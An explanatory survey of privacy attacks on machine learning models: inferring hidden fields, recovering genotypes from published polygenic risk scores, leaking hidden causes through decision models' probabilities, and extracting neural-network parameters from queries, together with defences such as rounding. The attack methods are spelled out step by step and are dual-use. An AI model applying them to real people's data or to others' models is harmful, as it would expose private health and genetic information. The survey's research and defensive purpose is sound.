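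Reconstructing a typical example of a class does less harm when the class contains many people. Inverting the sepsis model would produce a profile of an elderly patient with very high lactate and rapid breathing, which any doctor could have described without the model.

A useful check is whether a reconstruction is closer to the original than the average image of its class. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) made this comparison in a different setting, where the attacker saw a summary message from an audit for wrong labels. On a similarity measure where higher means closer to the original, the reconstructions scored 12.4 decibels and the class average scored 12.6, so the attack had recovered what the class looked like but nothing more about the individual image.

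### Filling in one hidden field

Attribute inference requires a much smaller search, since the attacker only has to try each possible value of the missing field. The attacker usually knows the other fields and the true value of the outcome that the model predicts.

Fredrikson and colleagues tested this on a decision tree, a model that sorts records through a series of questions. The tree predicted how happy people were in their marriages, and the hidden field was whether they had watched X-rated films in the past year. When the attacker could only query the tree, 39% of the people the attack flagged had answered yes. An attacker who downloaded the tree also got the number of training records that followed each path through it. Everyone this attack flagged had answered yes, but it found only 0.7% of such people, or about 20. Its precision was much worse on people outside the training data.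 Small counts probably explain the difference, because a path that only one or two people in the training data followed practically describes them.

Mehnaz and colleagues designed two attacks that only need to query the model. Their score-based attack submits the record once with each possible value of the hidden field. If only one value leads to the correct prediction, the attack chooses it. If several do, it chooses the one with the highest confidence, and if none does, it chooses the one whose wrong prediction has the lowest confidence. The label-only attack collects the records for which exactly one value leads to the correct prediction and uses them to train a second model, which guesses the hidden field for every record. Both attacks need the same number of queries.

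On census data, the attacker tried to infer whether people were married from a model that predicted whether they earned over $50,000. By the counts in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, the score-based attack was right for 70.3% of people and the label-only attack for 70.1%. But the attacker already knows each person's income bracket, and guessing "married" for everyone who earns over $50,000 and "single" for everyone else is also right for 70.1%. The similar accuracy of the two attacks therefore reveals little about how much labels or scores leak, since the correlation between income and marriage accounts for nearly all of their success.

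Scores helped more on a survey of 331 people, where the hidden field was one of four age groups. The score-based attack was right 47% of the time and the label-only attack 40%, compared with 28% for always guessing the most common group. For 75 of the people, the model's prediction was correct with only one of the four age groups, and the label-only attack was right for 96% of them.

Mehnaz and colleagues found that their attacks worked equally well on people outside the training data, though they could not check this on the small survey. Yeom and colleagues subtract attackers' success on the general population from their success on the training set. By that standard, such an attack reveals nothing specific to the training set.

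### Inference or ordinary statistics?

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared these attacks with imputation, the standard statistical practice of predicting a missing field from the other fields. An attacker using imputation needs some similar records but no access to the model. When they re-tested the score-based attack of Mehnaz and colleagues on census records, it inferred race correctly 6% of the time, whereas always guessing the most common race was correct 78% of the time. The attack was slightly more accurate than imputation for gender (63% against 59%), but on hospital records it was less accurate than imputation for both gender and ethnicity.

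As well as measuring average accuracy, Jayaraman and Evans had each attacker name the 100 people most likely to have a particular value. The next table gives the share of those 100 who had it. About 28% of the hospital patients were Hispanic and 6% of the people in the census data were Asian. The last two columns show attacks that combine imputation with access to the model.

| Hidden value | Similar records the attacker has | Imputation alone | With scores | With parameters |
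|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| Hispanic | 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| Hispanic | 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |
| Asian | 5,000 | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Asian | 500 | 25% | 27% | 85% |
| Asian | 50 | 55% | 60% | 73% |

With 5,000 records, the attacker did not clearly benefit from the model at any access level. With fewer records, access to scores helped a little, usually within the margin of error, while access to parameters helped a great deal. Without imputation, the score-based attack did no better than random guessing.

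The white-box attack uses the activity of the network's neurons, the small units whose outputs feed into the final answer. The attacker takes records whose hidden field it knows and finds the ten neurons whose activity correlates most closely with the value it is looking for. It then runs each target's record through the network and takes a weighted average of those ten neurons' outputs. The network was trained to predict something else, such as a surgical procedure, so information about the hidden field may barely affect its final scores.

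The white-box attack also picked out some people whom imputation missed. Among the hospital records, it rated an average of 76 people as very likely to be Hispanic when imputation, using 5,000 records, had rated them as unlikely to be. About half of them were Hispanic, compared with 28% of all patients.

The leaked information here is mostly about the population, so removing the most exposed people from the training set and retraining did little to reduce the risk. Training with differential privacy also did little, because it limits the influence of any one record but still lets the model learn patterns that thousands of records share.

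## Reading a private input back from a released score

The attacks that combined a model with imputation relied mainly on patterns shared by many people. A released score can reveal one person's data more directly because the model calculated the score from that data. The attacker usually has a single number that a study published or a patient posted, and can't use bisection to learn more because that would require resubmitting a record the attacker doesn't have. The number of digits in the score therefore strongly affects how much the attacker can learn.

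An attacker who has the sepsis model's four parameters and knows the 71-year-old's age and breathing rate can calculate the patient's lactate level from the score. A score of 0.8731 gives a lactate level of 3.10. If the score is rounded to 0.87, the level is between 3.02 and 3.12, so it must be 3.1 if the laboratory reports one decimal place. If the score is rounded to 0.9, the level could be anywhere from 2.88 to 4.23. If the model releases only the label "high risk", the level could be anything above 1.90.

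The same algebra works on models with more outputs. *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studies a bank and a financial-technology company that train one model on different fields of data about the same customers. The bank sees the parameters and the output probabilities, and tries to calculate the company's fields. A two-class logistic regression gives it one equation per prediction. With c classes, the differences between the logarithms of the probabilities give it c − 1 equations, generally enough to solve for c − 1 unknown fields. On a dataset with eleven classes, one prediction was enough to recover ten fields exactly.

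Rounding the probabilities to three decimals had little effect on this attack, but rounding them to one decimal made it worse than random guessing. The attack's equations use logarithms, which magnify errors in small probabilities. *PRIVEE* (2025) proposes a defence that perturbs the scores, and leaves this attack out of its tests because the attack needs the unperturbed scores.

One equation normally can't determine fifty unknowns. It can be enough, though, if each unknown has only three possible values.

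### Fifty genotypes in one number

People have two copies of most chromosomes, one from each parent. At a position where human DNA commonly varies, a person therefore carries zero, one or two copies of a particular variant. This number is the person's genotype at that position. A polygenic risk score adds up many genotypes to estimate someone's inherited risk of a disease:

score = (β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + β_N g_N) / 2N

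Here g is the number of copies of each variant, β is the variant's weight, and N is the number of variants. Testing companies such as 23andMe give customers these scores. Some studies publish them for anonymous participants, and people post their own online to ask for advice. The weights are public too, in a database called the PGS Catalog, so the attacker has the model's full parameters and one continuous score.

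*Privacy with Good Taste* had already proposed a way to measure the privacy risks of such scores. In *Private information leakage from polygenic risk scores*, Nikitin and Gürsoy (2026) went further and recovered the genotypes. They treated the task as a subset-sum problem, which involves finding the numbers in a list that add up to a given total. Here, each number can count zero, one or two times.

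An earlier poster of the same title, by Nikitin and Gürsoy (2025), has a small example. Six variants have weights of 0.374, 0.253, 0.399, 0.755, 0.531 and 0.414, and the weighted sum is 1.967 before the division by 2N. There are 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations. Instead of trying them all, the attacker lists the 27 possible sums of the first three variants and the 27 possible sums of the last three, then looks for pairs that add up to 1.967. Two pairs do:

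- 0.905 + 1.062, from the genotypes 0, 2, 1, 0, 2, 0
- 0.798 + 1.169, from the genotypes 0, 0, 2, 1, 0, 1

To choose between them, the attacker multiplies the population frequencies of the genotypes in each combination. If 30% of all chromosome copies carry each variant, then about 49% of people have no copies of a given variant, 42% have one and 9% have two. The second combination is about 4.7 times as probable as the first, because it contains the rare two-copy genotype only once. The attacker therefore picks the second, though this guess will sometimes be wrong.

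Fifty variants allow 3⁵⁰ combinations, about 7 × 10²³, and even the two half-lists would have up to 847 billion entries each. Nikitin and Gürsoy shorten these lists by dropping partial sums that can no longer reach the target, searching with rounded-down weights before checking candidates at full precision, and keeping only the most probable combination that produces each sum. Solving 298 scores took an average of 2 hours and 40 minutes of computing and 127 GB of memory per person, according to the study's code repository, G2Lab's *Private Information Leakage from Polygenic Risk Scores*.

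An attacker with several scores for the same person can chain them, since one variant often affects several diseases. The attacker solves the score with the fewest variants first and carries those genotypes into the next. If a later score then has no solution, an earlier guess was probably wrong. In a step Nikitin and Gürsoy call self-repair, the attacker solves the later score from scratch and tries its possible solutions, most probable first, until one also fits the earlier scores.

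### How well it worked

The test used 2,535 genomes from the public 1000 Genomes Project and 298 scores, which had fewer than 50 variants each and together covered 2,654 different variants. The median accuracy was 94.6%, with about 2,450 genotypes right per person. According to the poster, always guessing the most common genotype was right 70% of the time, so using the scores eliminated roughly four fifths of that method's errors. In a test on fifty people, accuracy fell only to 92.7% when the attacker did not know a person's ancestry.

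Accuracy was higher for people of African and East Asian ancestry than for Europeans. Most of the underlying genetic studies recruited Europeans, and many of the variants they selected are very rare or nearly universal in other populations, which makes them easy to guess. These guesses do little to distinguish one person from another, and these groups were no easier to re-identify.

To test re-identification, Nikitin and Gürsoy used a standard kinship method to simulate a search on a genealogy website, where users can upload genotypes to look for relatives. The search matched the recovered genotypes of all 2,535 people to their own genomes. It also identified parents, children and siblings with about 90% precision and recall, though only 68 people had a close relative in the data.

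Of the 4,723 published models in the PGS Catalog, at least 447 would be vulnerable if someone released a patient's score. This count is based on the number of variants in each model and the precision of its weights. The experiment tested the attack on 298 of the 447, using scores calculated directly from the genomes at full precision. A customer who posts a percentile or a score with two decimals reveals far less.

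In New York Genome Center's *Sharing genetic risk scores can unwittingly reveal secrets* (2026), Gürsoy describes the risk as low but real under some conditions. Ying Wang of Massachusetts General Hospital says in the same article that existing data protections and computing costs further limit the risk, but that clinics should treat small models as potentially sensitive.

### Digits with no medical meaning

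The attack depends on the precision of the weights, and the median in the catalogue is 15 decimal places. No study measures a genetic effect that finely. The poster shows part of a ten-variant model for cervical cancer in which one weight is 0.3576744442718159, the natural logarithm of 1.43. The researchers had presumably estimated that the variant multiplies the odds of disease by 1.43 and then taken the logarithm. The other three weights shown are the logarithms of 1.36, 1.39 and 1/1.42. Taking logarithms added digits that contain no information about cancer but give almost every combination of genotypes its own sum.

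Nikitin and Gürsoy predict whether a score is solvable from its density,

d = N / log₃(W),

where W is the largest weight written as a whole number, without its decimal point. The denominator is roughly the number of base-three digits in that weight. Since each genotype is also one base-three digit, density compares the length of the secret with the length of the numbers that encode it. Below a density of 1, a score usually has a single solution. Above it, several combinations fit, and the attacker depends on population frequencies to choose. In tests with progressively rounded weights, the attack was hardly better than guessing the commonest genotypes once density passed 2.5.

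With 15 decimal places, log₃(W) is about 31, so a model with 50 variants has a density of 1.6. The density would reach 2.5 at about 79 variants, which fits Nikitin and Gürsoy's estimate that the attack could extend to 80.

Counting bits gives a similar result. A weighted sum that ranges from 0 to 20 in steps of 10⁻¹⁵ carries at most 54 bits. Fifty genotypes would hold 79 bits if the three values of each were equally likely, but they hold less when the variants are rare. If 10% of chromosome copies carry a variant, its genotype has only about 0.76 bits of uncertainty. Fifty such variants have 38 bits, which the sum could in principle convey in full. At 30%, the total is 67 bits, so some ambiguity must remain. This agrees with the experiment, where genotypes were hardest to recover for variants that about half of the copies carry.

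A decile shows only which tenth of the population a person falls in, so it carries at most 3.3 of those 79 bits. All 298 scores together, released as deciles, could carry at most 990 bits, while 2,654 three-valued genotypes can hold about 4,200.

Nikitin and Gürsoy propose rounding the weights step by step until the density is high enough to defeat the attack. According to the formula, a 48-variant model of type 1 diabetes reaches that point when its weights are rounded to about nine decimals. A study could publish precise weights for other researchers and rounded ones for clinics, or keep the precise weights and round each person's score before sharing it. Because rounding moves each weight by less than a billionth, it left the distribution of scores almost unchanged.

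Either version protects a patient only if the released score has fewer digits. If a clinic calculates with precise weights and prints the full result, publishing rounded weights gives little protection, because an attacker can find the precise weights elsewhere or recalculate them from the odds ratios. Nikitin and Gürsoy also warn that density is a practical indicator, not a guarantee.

Differential privacy is another possible safeguard, but it fits this problem badly. Luo and colleagues point out that the protected record is now the model's input. A strict guarantee would require the output to stay nearly the same whatever the input was, which would make a risk score useless.

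### Matching a score without solving it

An attacker who already has an anonymous genetic database can look for a known patient in it without recovering any genotypes, by calculating everyone's score and comparing it with the patient's. The attacker might be an insider or a researcher with legitimate access to the database. In UK Biobank, a British research cohort of about 487,000 people, a single score based on 27 variants uniquely identified 95% of participants, on average across different weight precisions. With 14 variants, the median number of people per score was two.

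Coarse bins give less protection here because the attacker needs far fewer bits, about 19 to pick out one person among 487,000. One decile leaves almost 49,000 candidates, but seven independent deciles have ten million possible combinations, and about 95% of the cohort would have a unique one. Real scores are partly correlated, so the attacker would need somewhat more than seven. Nikitin and Gürsoy cite a consumer report with over 40 risk scores. Publishing all of them as deciles would stop the subset-sum search but still let an attacker single out almost everyone.

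### Five views of the same answer

In the genetic case, the model is a public formula and the secret is dozens of bits long. *TUPLE-Bench* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a much smaller secret and models whose parameters the attacker doesn't have. It studied typed decision models, which are services that choose from a fixed list of options and return the choice, a probability for each option and often a separate confidence value.

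In one of the benchmark's scenarios, a dispatcher may know that a parcel is late, but not whether it missed its connection or the sorting centre fell behind. The model reads a confidential report and chooses among four permitted categories, such as delay or damage, which never include the causes. The benchmark has 720 pairs of invented cases from delivery, equipment repair and IT support. The two cases in a pair have the same public facts and the same correct category, and differ only in the hidden cause and the evidence for it.

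Yang and colleagues saved one response per case from each of nine models and derived five views of each response. For each view, they trained attack programs on labelled examples from the same model and tested them on 288 new cases. The attacker knew the correct category and the two candidate causes, so guessing would be right half the time.

| What the recipient sees | Hidden cause recovered, range over nine models |
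|---|---|
| No output | 50% |
| Category | 51.04%–57.64% |
| Category and confidence | 56.25%–66.32% |
| Category and probabilities | 62.50%–77.78% |
| Category, probabilities and confidence | 62.85%–75.35% |

The correct category is the same for both causes, so the category reveals the cause mainly when the model chooses the wrong one. JevK5, which chose the wrong category most often (in 15.6% of cases), also had the highest recovery from the category alone, and Clef, which was wrong in only 2.4%, had the lowest. The membership attack that uses a single label also relies on the model's errors.

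Probabilities reveal more because the evidence for one cause can shift a little probability towards a particular wrong category. For four models, recovery was slightly lower with the full output than with the probabilities without the confidence value. Extra information can't make the best possible attack worse, so this reflects the limits of the attack programs and the small test set.

A separate test by Yang and colleagues shows that a model's probabilities can reveal a cause even when its chosen label withholds it. They gave the models a list of sixteen causes and an option to withhold, and told them to choose that option if the recipient wasn't allowed to know the cause. A model called Sage did so in 98.96% of cases, but in 98.25% of those responses, the true cause had the highest probability of the sixteen. Across all nine models, either the chosen option or the probabilities of the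 remaining options identified the cause in 91.88% to 99.93% of cases.

Withholding the probabilities makes the output less useful to honest users. Yang and colleagues simulated three kinds of decision, each with invented costs. In one, a wrong route costs 10 units and asking a trusted reviewer costs 2. In all 27 combinations of model and task, average costs were between 9.52% and 75.68% lower with the full output than with the category alone. Adding only the confidence value to the category was a worse trade-off. It raised recovery for every model, though for one the increase was within the margin of error, and it sometimes slightly raised the cost of decisions.

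### Rounding around the users' decisions

Honest users don't need every digit, only enough to make the same decisions. Workflow-constrained privacy quantization, the defence that Yang and colleagues propose, uses this fact:

1. The service works out what its users' software would do with the original answer in 18 situations, which combine the three tasks with six sets of costs.
2. It goes through a fixed list of substitute probabilities and confidence values, starting with the most evenly spread.
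3. It releases the first substitute that keeps the category and leads to the same decision in all 18 situations. If none does, it releases the original answer.

Two answers therefore become identical if they have the same public facts and lead to the same decisions. This is a form of binning, with the bin edges wherever a user's decision would change. Yang and colleagues compared it with simpler changes to the probabilities on three models, and retrained the attack programs against each defence. The table gives the share of hidden causes the attack programs recovered.

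| Released answer | TypeSafe | OpenJev | Clef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.75% | 62.15% | 76.39% |
| Probabilities rounded to 0.1 | 66.32% | 59.03% | 67.36% |
| Random noise added to probabilities | 61.69% | 57.29% | 62.27% |
| Workflow-constrained quantization | 58.68% | 51.04% | 51.74% |

The new method reduced recovery by 10 to 25 percentage points and changed no decision in any test case. Almost all the remaining leakage comes from the decisions themselves. An attacker can recover these by running the same software on the released answer, so no defence that preserves all 18 decisions could hide them. The guarantee covers only those 18 situations, so a user with different costs might decide differently. The substitute numbers are also no longer meaningful as probabilities.

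Plain rounding was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it left the confidence value untouched, while the new method replaced it. In the earlier test, the category and confidence alone gave recovery rates of 60.76%, 59.03% and 61.46% for these three models. Even if rounding had removed all the information from the probabilities, recovery would probably have stayed near 60%, and for OpenJev it fell to exactly that level. The comparison doesn't show how well rounding the whole answer would work.

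The estimates are also imprecise, because 288 cases per model leave each estimate with a margin of error of about four percentage points. In a separate run on TypeSafe that withheld the users' decisions from the attack programs, rounding reduced recovery by 6.25 points instead of 2.43.

The percentages are also hard to apply elsewhere because AI models wrote all the benchmark's cases, and an attacker in a real company would seldom know that the cause was one of exactly two. But the attacks only read saved answers, and someone who could submit altered reports and watch the probabilities change might learn considerably more.

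### Exact sums and broad patterns

The attack on the 48-variant diabetes model needs scores with more than nine decimals, while decision models still leak when their probabilities have only one decimal. Part of the reason is that the decision models' secret is smaller. Separating two causes takes only one bit, and four probabilities in steps of 0.1 can carry about eight bits.

How the output encodes the secret also matters. In the six-variant example, the genotypes 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 give a sum of 1.971, only 0.004 above the released 1.967, but they match one of the two combinations that fit the released score at only two positions and the other at only one. A nearly correct sum can therefore come from a very different genome. If the sum were released as 2.0, 20 of the 729 combinations would fit instead of two. By contrast, similar probabilities often come from the same cause, and rounding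 preserves most of that pattern.

Luo and colleagues tested two attacks on the same models. Their equation-solving attack failed when they rounded probabilities to one decimal. The second attack, which used the models' outputs for many customers to learn how the bank's fields relate to the company's, worked about as well with rounding as without it.

Nikitin and Gürsoy note that if one variant's weight in a polygenic score is far larger than the others, the scores may form three separate clusters, one for each number of copies of that variant. A score rounded to very few decimals, or even reported only as low, medium or high, could then reveal the genotype at that position.

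## From answers to parameters

The attack on genetic scores needed each formula's weights, which were public. When a model's parameters are secret, an attacker who can choose the queries may be able to calculate them from the answers, which gives the attacker white-box access without further queries. Calculating the parameters of a simple risk score costs a few cents. For a small neural network that returns only labels, it has so far taken billions of queries.

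### Thirty-one equations

A logistic regression with 30 inputs has 31 parameters, which are 30 weights and a constant β. If the model returns an exact probability p for a record x, the attacker can convert it into a logit and write down a linear equation:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀x₃₀ + β = log(p / (1 − p)).

The attacker chose x and can see p, so only the parameters are unknown. Thirty-one queries give 31 equations, enough to solve for all the parameters as long as no equation follows from the others. The simplest set of queries is one record plus 30 copies of it, each with a different input changed. In the sepsis model, adding one unit to the 71-year-old's lactate raises her probability from 0.8731 to 0.9442 and her logit from 1.929 to 2.829, so the weight of lactate is 0.9. No query depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send them all in one batch.

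With labels alone, the attacker must find points on the decision boundary by bisection, which takes about 20 queries per point. After finding the first point, it changes one of the other inputs by a known amount and bisects again to see how far the boundary moved. In the sepsis model, adding ten years to the patient's age lowers the boundary by a third of a unit of lactate. With 30 inputs, the attacker needs the starting point and 29 such comparisons, or about 600 queries. These queries determine the whole boundary but, as before, leave the scale of the parameters unknown.

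Probabilities rounded to one decimal also reveal the scale, because they change at known thresholds. An attacker can calculate all 31 parameters from 30 points on one threshold and one point on another, which takes about 620 queries. Rounding therefore multiplies the number of queries by 20, but it doesn't hide any parameters from an attacker who can choose the inputs freely.

An attacker who ignores the rounding and solves the equations does worse. The true lactate weight is 0.9. From the two sepsis scores above, this attacker calculates 0.900 when the scores have four decimals, 0.897 with three and 0.851 with two. With one decimal, both scores round to 0.9, so the calculated weight is zero.

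### Extraction from commercial services

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) tested equation solving on models trained on public data. Copying a two-class logistic regression took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than a billionth. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per 1,000 predictions, each copy would have cost less than ten cents.

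The method also works with more classes and on small neural networks. The equations are then no longer linear, so the attacker searches for parameters that fit the answers, much as in ordinary training. The table gives the average number of queries and how often the copy matched the target on test records. The label attack trains a copy on the answers so far, queries the points where the copy's predictions are least certain, and repeats. For the neural networks, this worked only slightly better than random queries.

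| Target | With probabilities | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 queries, 100% | 827 queries, over 99% |
| Regression with several classes | 260 queries, 100% | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% |
| Network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% | 108,200 queries, 99.2% |

An older label attack that bisects along each input, like the one in the 30-input example, took about 2,050 queries on the two-class models, 50 times as many as with probabilities.

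Tramèr and colleagues then rounded the probabilities returned by the multiclass models. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to three or two weakened it, but it still produced much better copies than labels alone allowed. Of the services they studied, BigML already rounded to five decimals, while Amazon gave 16 significant digits. The queries in the equation-solving attack were chosen in advance, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the rounding thresholds.

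Decision trees gave different results because their scores don't change gradually. Every record that reaches the same end point of a tree, called a leaf, gets the same label and confidence value. The attacker uses this pair to identify the leaf, then changes one field at a time and uses binary search to find where the pair changes. Rounding can give two leaves the same pair, and the attack then misses the split between them. On two of the classification trees, the attack worked as well as before until the confidence values were rounded to two decimals. On the others, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened it. Trees that predict a number, such as a price, were unaffected because the prediction itself identifies the leaf.

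BigML also accepted records with missing fields and answered them from partway down the tree, which let the attacker map the tree from the top. On a 26-leaf credit-scoring tree hosted by BigML, the attack recovered every path in about ten minutes with 1,150 queries, compared with 1,722 without incomplete records.

By default, Amazon's service sorted numerical *inputs* into bins before applying the logistic regression, which complicated the attack. Tramèr and colleagues found the bin edges by bisection and then solved the equations as usual. Extracting a model of census incomes took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds, and cost 15 cents. The bin edges also leak a little information about the training data, because Amazon placed them so that each bin held an equal share of it. In all these tests, the researchers attacked models they had trained in their own accounts.

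### Extracting first, reconstructing afterwards

A copied model can make other attacks easier. The simplest of the face-recognition models that Fredrikson and colleagues attacked has 412,160 parameters. Tramèr and colleagues later copied it with 41,216 queries, and the copy's probabilities differed from the original's by around a thousandth. White-box reconstruction on the copy gave faces that looked the same as those reconstructed from the original.

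The queries would take less than an hour and solving the equations took ten hours, after which the attacker could reconstruct all 40 people with almost no further work. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that attacking the 40 people directly through scores would take about 800,000 queries, 20 times as many as recovering the parameters first. That estimate seems too low, since it allows only 20,600 queries per person, enough for one step of a search that usually takes several.

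For some models, extracting the parameters also exposes training data. Kernel logistic regression, a less common method, stores training records among its parameters and makes predictions by comparing new records with them. When Tramèr and colleagues solved the equations for such a model trained on handwritten digits, the solution included images that resembled individual training examples.

### How kinks expose neurons

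A copy trained on a larger network's answers may behave similarly but have different parameters. Cryptographers have developed a more exact method for networks made of ReLU neurons, a very common kind. Each neuron calculates a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, a·x + b. If the result is positive, the neuron is "on" and outputs that result. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero.

The network's raw outputs, or logits, change linearly with the input as long as no neuron switches on or off. When a neuron switches, the slope changes abruptly. An attacker who sees the logits can find where this happens by measuring the slope at points along a line through the input space.

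The change in slope reveals the neuron's weights up to an unknown multiplier. If the slopes with the neuron off are g, one for each input, then the slopes with it on are g + c·a, where a is the list of weights and c is an unknown number that depends on the later layers. The difference is c·a. Suppose the neuron has weights of 2 and −1 and c is 3. The two slopes then change by 6 and −3, so the attacker learns that the first weight is minus two times the second. The attacker can then find the constant b because a·x + b is zero at the kink.

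The size of c doesn't matter, because doubling a neuron's weights and constant while halving the next layer's weights on its output leaves the network's answers unchanged. The sign does matter, because it determines on which side of the kink the neuron is active. Once the attacker has the weights and signs of the first layer, it can calculate that layer's outputs and attack the second layer in the same way.

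Until 2023, finding the neurons' signs was the obstacle, because the best general attack tried every combination of signs in a layer, which for 256 neurons means 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab et al., 2023) replaced this search with a statistical test. The attacker makes a small change to the input that affects one neuron more than the others in its layer. This usually moves the output more if the neuron is on, because the change then passes through it. Repeating the test at about 200 points was normally enough to determine the sign, though the last hidden layer needed a different method.

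They tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. Finding all 2,048 signs took about half an hour on a 256-core computer, not including the time to find the weights, for which they used the earlier method.

### Bends in the decision boundary

These attacks measure tiny differences between outputs, so they need many digits. If the model returns only labels, the kinks themselves are invisible. But the decision boundary is flat wherever no neuron switches, and it generally bends where it crosses a kink. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, use these bends to recover the neurons:

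1. The attacker bisects between two inputs with different labels to reach the boundary.
2. It moves along the boundary in a straight line until the boundary bends away.
3. It measures the tilt of the boundary on both sides of the bend, with a separate bisection for each input direction.
4. It calculates the edge where the two flat pieces meet. The whole edge lies within the neuron's kink, but the kink could still be at any angle around it.
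5. It finds another bend caused by the same neuron. Two different edges determine the kink, just as two different lines determine a plane in three dimensions, and the kink gives the weights up to a factor.

The attacker sorts the bends by neuron by checking which edges fit into a single kink, since edges from different neurons almost never do. In deeper layers, the attacker needs more than two bends per neuron, because it can't learn anything about the connections of previous-layer neurons that are off.

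To find a neuron's sign, the attacker starts at a bend that the neuron causes in the boundary and measures how far it can follow the boundary on each side before a neuron in a later layer causes another bend. This distance tends to be shorter on the side where the first neuron is on, because more of the change reaches the later layers. A single comparison is unreliable, so the attacker takes a majority vote over 100 to 1,000 bends.

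With two classes, the same approach should also work on rounded probabilities, since every rounding threshold is another boundary that bends at the kinks.

An earlier label attack, presented at Asiacrypt 2024, still tried every combination of signs. According to Carlini and colleagues, its running time was therefore exponential, it worked only with two classes, and it was demonstrated on networks with at most four neurons. The running time of their own attack is polynomial, meaning that it grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of doubling with every extra neuron. They tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 network with 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. On a 256-core machine, it took about 16 hours to recover the weights up to sign and 8.5 hours to recover all the signs correctly.

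Carlini and colleagues tested the steps separately and did not run a complete attack. To save time, they calculated the boundary's tilt from the network's own parameters, which a real attacker wouldn't have. When attacking each new layer, they assumed perfect knowledge of the earlier ones. They left out the time needed to sort the bends, which would have been weeks with their simple method. They also gave no total number of queries, although the deeper layers could require millions of bends.

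### Neurons that never switch

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) argues that the attack can find a neuron only if the neuron switches between on and off. Missing a neuron that is always off does no harm, because it contributes nothing to the answer. But a neuron that is always on passes information to the next layer without bending the boundary. The attack treats such a neuron as absent and so miscalculates the weights of later layers, and even one such neuron can make the attack fail.

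To see how common the problem is, they trained networks with 20 layers of 256 neurons on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. In each layer, they looked for the neurons that were most rarely on or most rarely off. The probability that these neurons would switch fell roughly exponentially with depth. The number of bends the attack found for a neuron was proportional to its chance of switching, so a neuron that switches a thousand times less often takes about a thousand times as many queries to find. The total number of queries therefore grows exponentially with depth.

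Earlier researchers knew about always-on neurons but thought them unimportant. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found none in their trained networks, which had eight hidden layers, and pointed out that the next layer could absorb one almost perfectly, since a neuron that never switches is a linear formula. Ito and colleagues use this idea to compensate for a missing neuron, estimating the combined effect of the neuron and the next layer from that layer's bends. The resulting network gives the same answers as the original as long as the neuron stays on.

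The objection is therefore convincing for deep networks if the aim is to recover every parameter. It matters less to someone who wants a working copy for a privacy attack, because a copy that is wrong only on extremely rare inputs would be almost as useful as an exact one.

### Complete attacks in 2026

Carlini and colleagues later carried out a complete attack using only labels, but on an artificial network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. They had made its weights perpendicular to one another and adjusted its constants so that each neuron was on about half the time, which makes the signs much easier to find.

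*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) presented the first complete attack on trained deep networks. Its method for finding the signs needs no extra queries. It compares a neuron's weights with the tilt of the boundary on each side of the bends already collected. On the side where the neuron is on, its weights help determine the tilt, so the similarity between the weights and the tilt varies more from bend to bend. In a test on 510 neurons with 50 bends each, this method found 506 of the signs correctly, and a further check corrected the other four. The older distance method found 337 correctly.

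The complete attack targeted four networks with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 16 neurons. Networks with four hidden layers had about 13,500 parameters, and those with six had about 14,100. The times in the table are for recovering the weights up to sign, after the attacker has collected the bends.

| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Time for the weights | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
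| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 25 seconds | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 66 minutes | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 2.5 minutes | 100.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 47 minutes | 99.7% |

For the networks with four hidden layers, recovering the signs took less than two minutes more. Collecting bends used almost all the queries, about 265,000 per bend. At Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction, the queries would cost about $530,000 for each smaller network and over $10 million for each larger one. At the 1,800 requests a minute quoted earlier for Google's image service, they would take between five and six years for a smaller network and more than a century for a larger one. The number of queries now limits this attack, since the calculations afterwards are quick.

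The attack recovered every neuron except those that were on for at most 1% of random inputs. The agreement figures were also measured on random noise, not on pictures of digits or clothes. The missing neurons may be on more often for real pictures, so the copies could agree less with the originals on the inputs users send.

These label attacks all assume the attacker knows the number of layers and neurons and can submit any numbers as inputs, with very high precision. A service that accepts only ordinary image files, with 256 brightness levels per colour, would make the small shifts impossible.

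Keeping the network's layout secret may not help much, at least if the service returns raw outputs. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, recover both the layout and the parameters by guessing each layer's size and starting the attack. If the guess is too large, the weights calculated for the next layer end in zeros, one for each extra neuron.

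Even a perfect extraction from labels gives the network's logits only up to scale, as with logistic regression.

### Copies that only behave alike

Most attackers can use a copy of the target instead of its original parameters. To make one, they collect unlabelled data, ask the target to label it, and train their own network on the answers. *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual version, in which the copy learns to match the target's full list of probabilities. If the target returns only labels, the attacker trains the copy as if those labels were correct. The attacker doesn't need to know the target's design, and can use public or artificial data. Methods that start with no data need an enormous number of queries.

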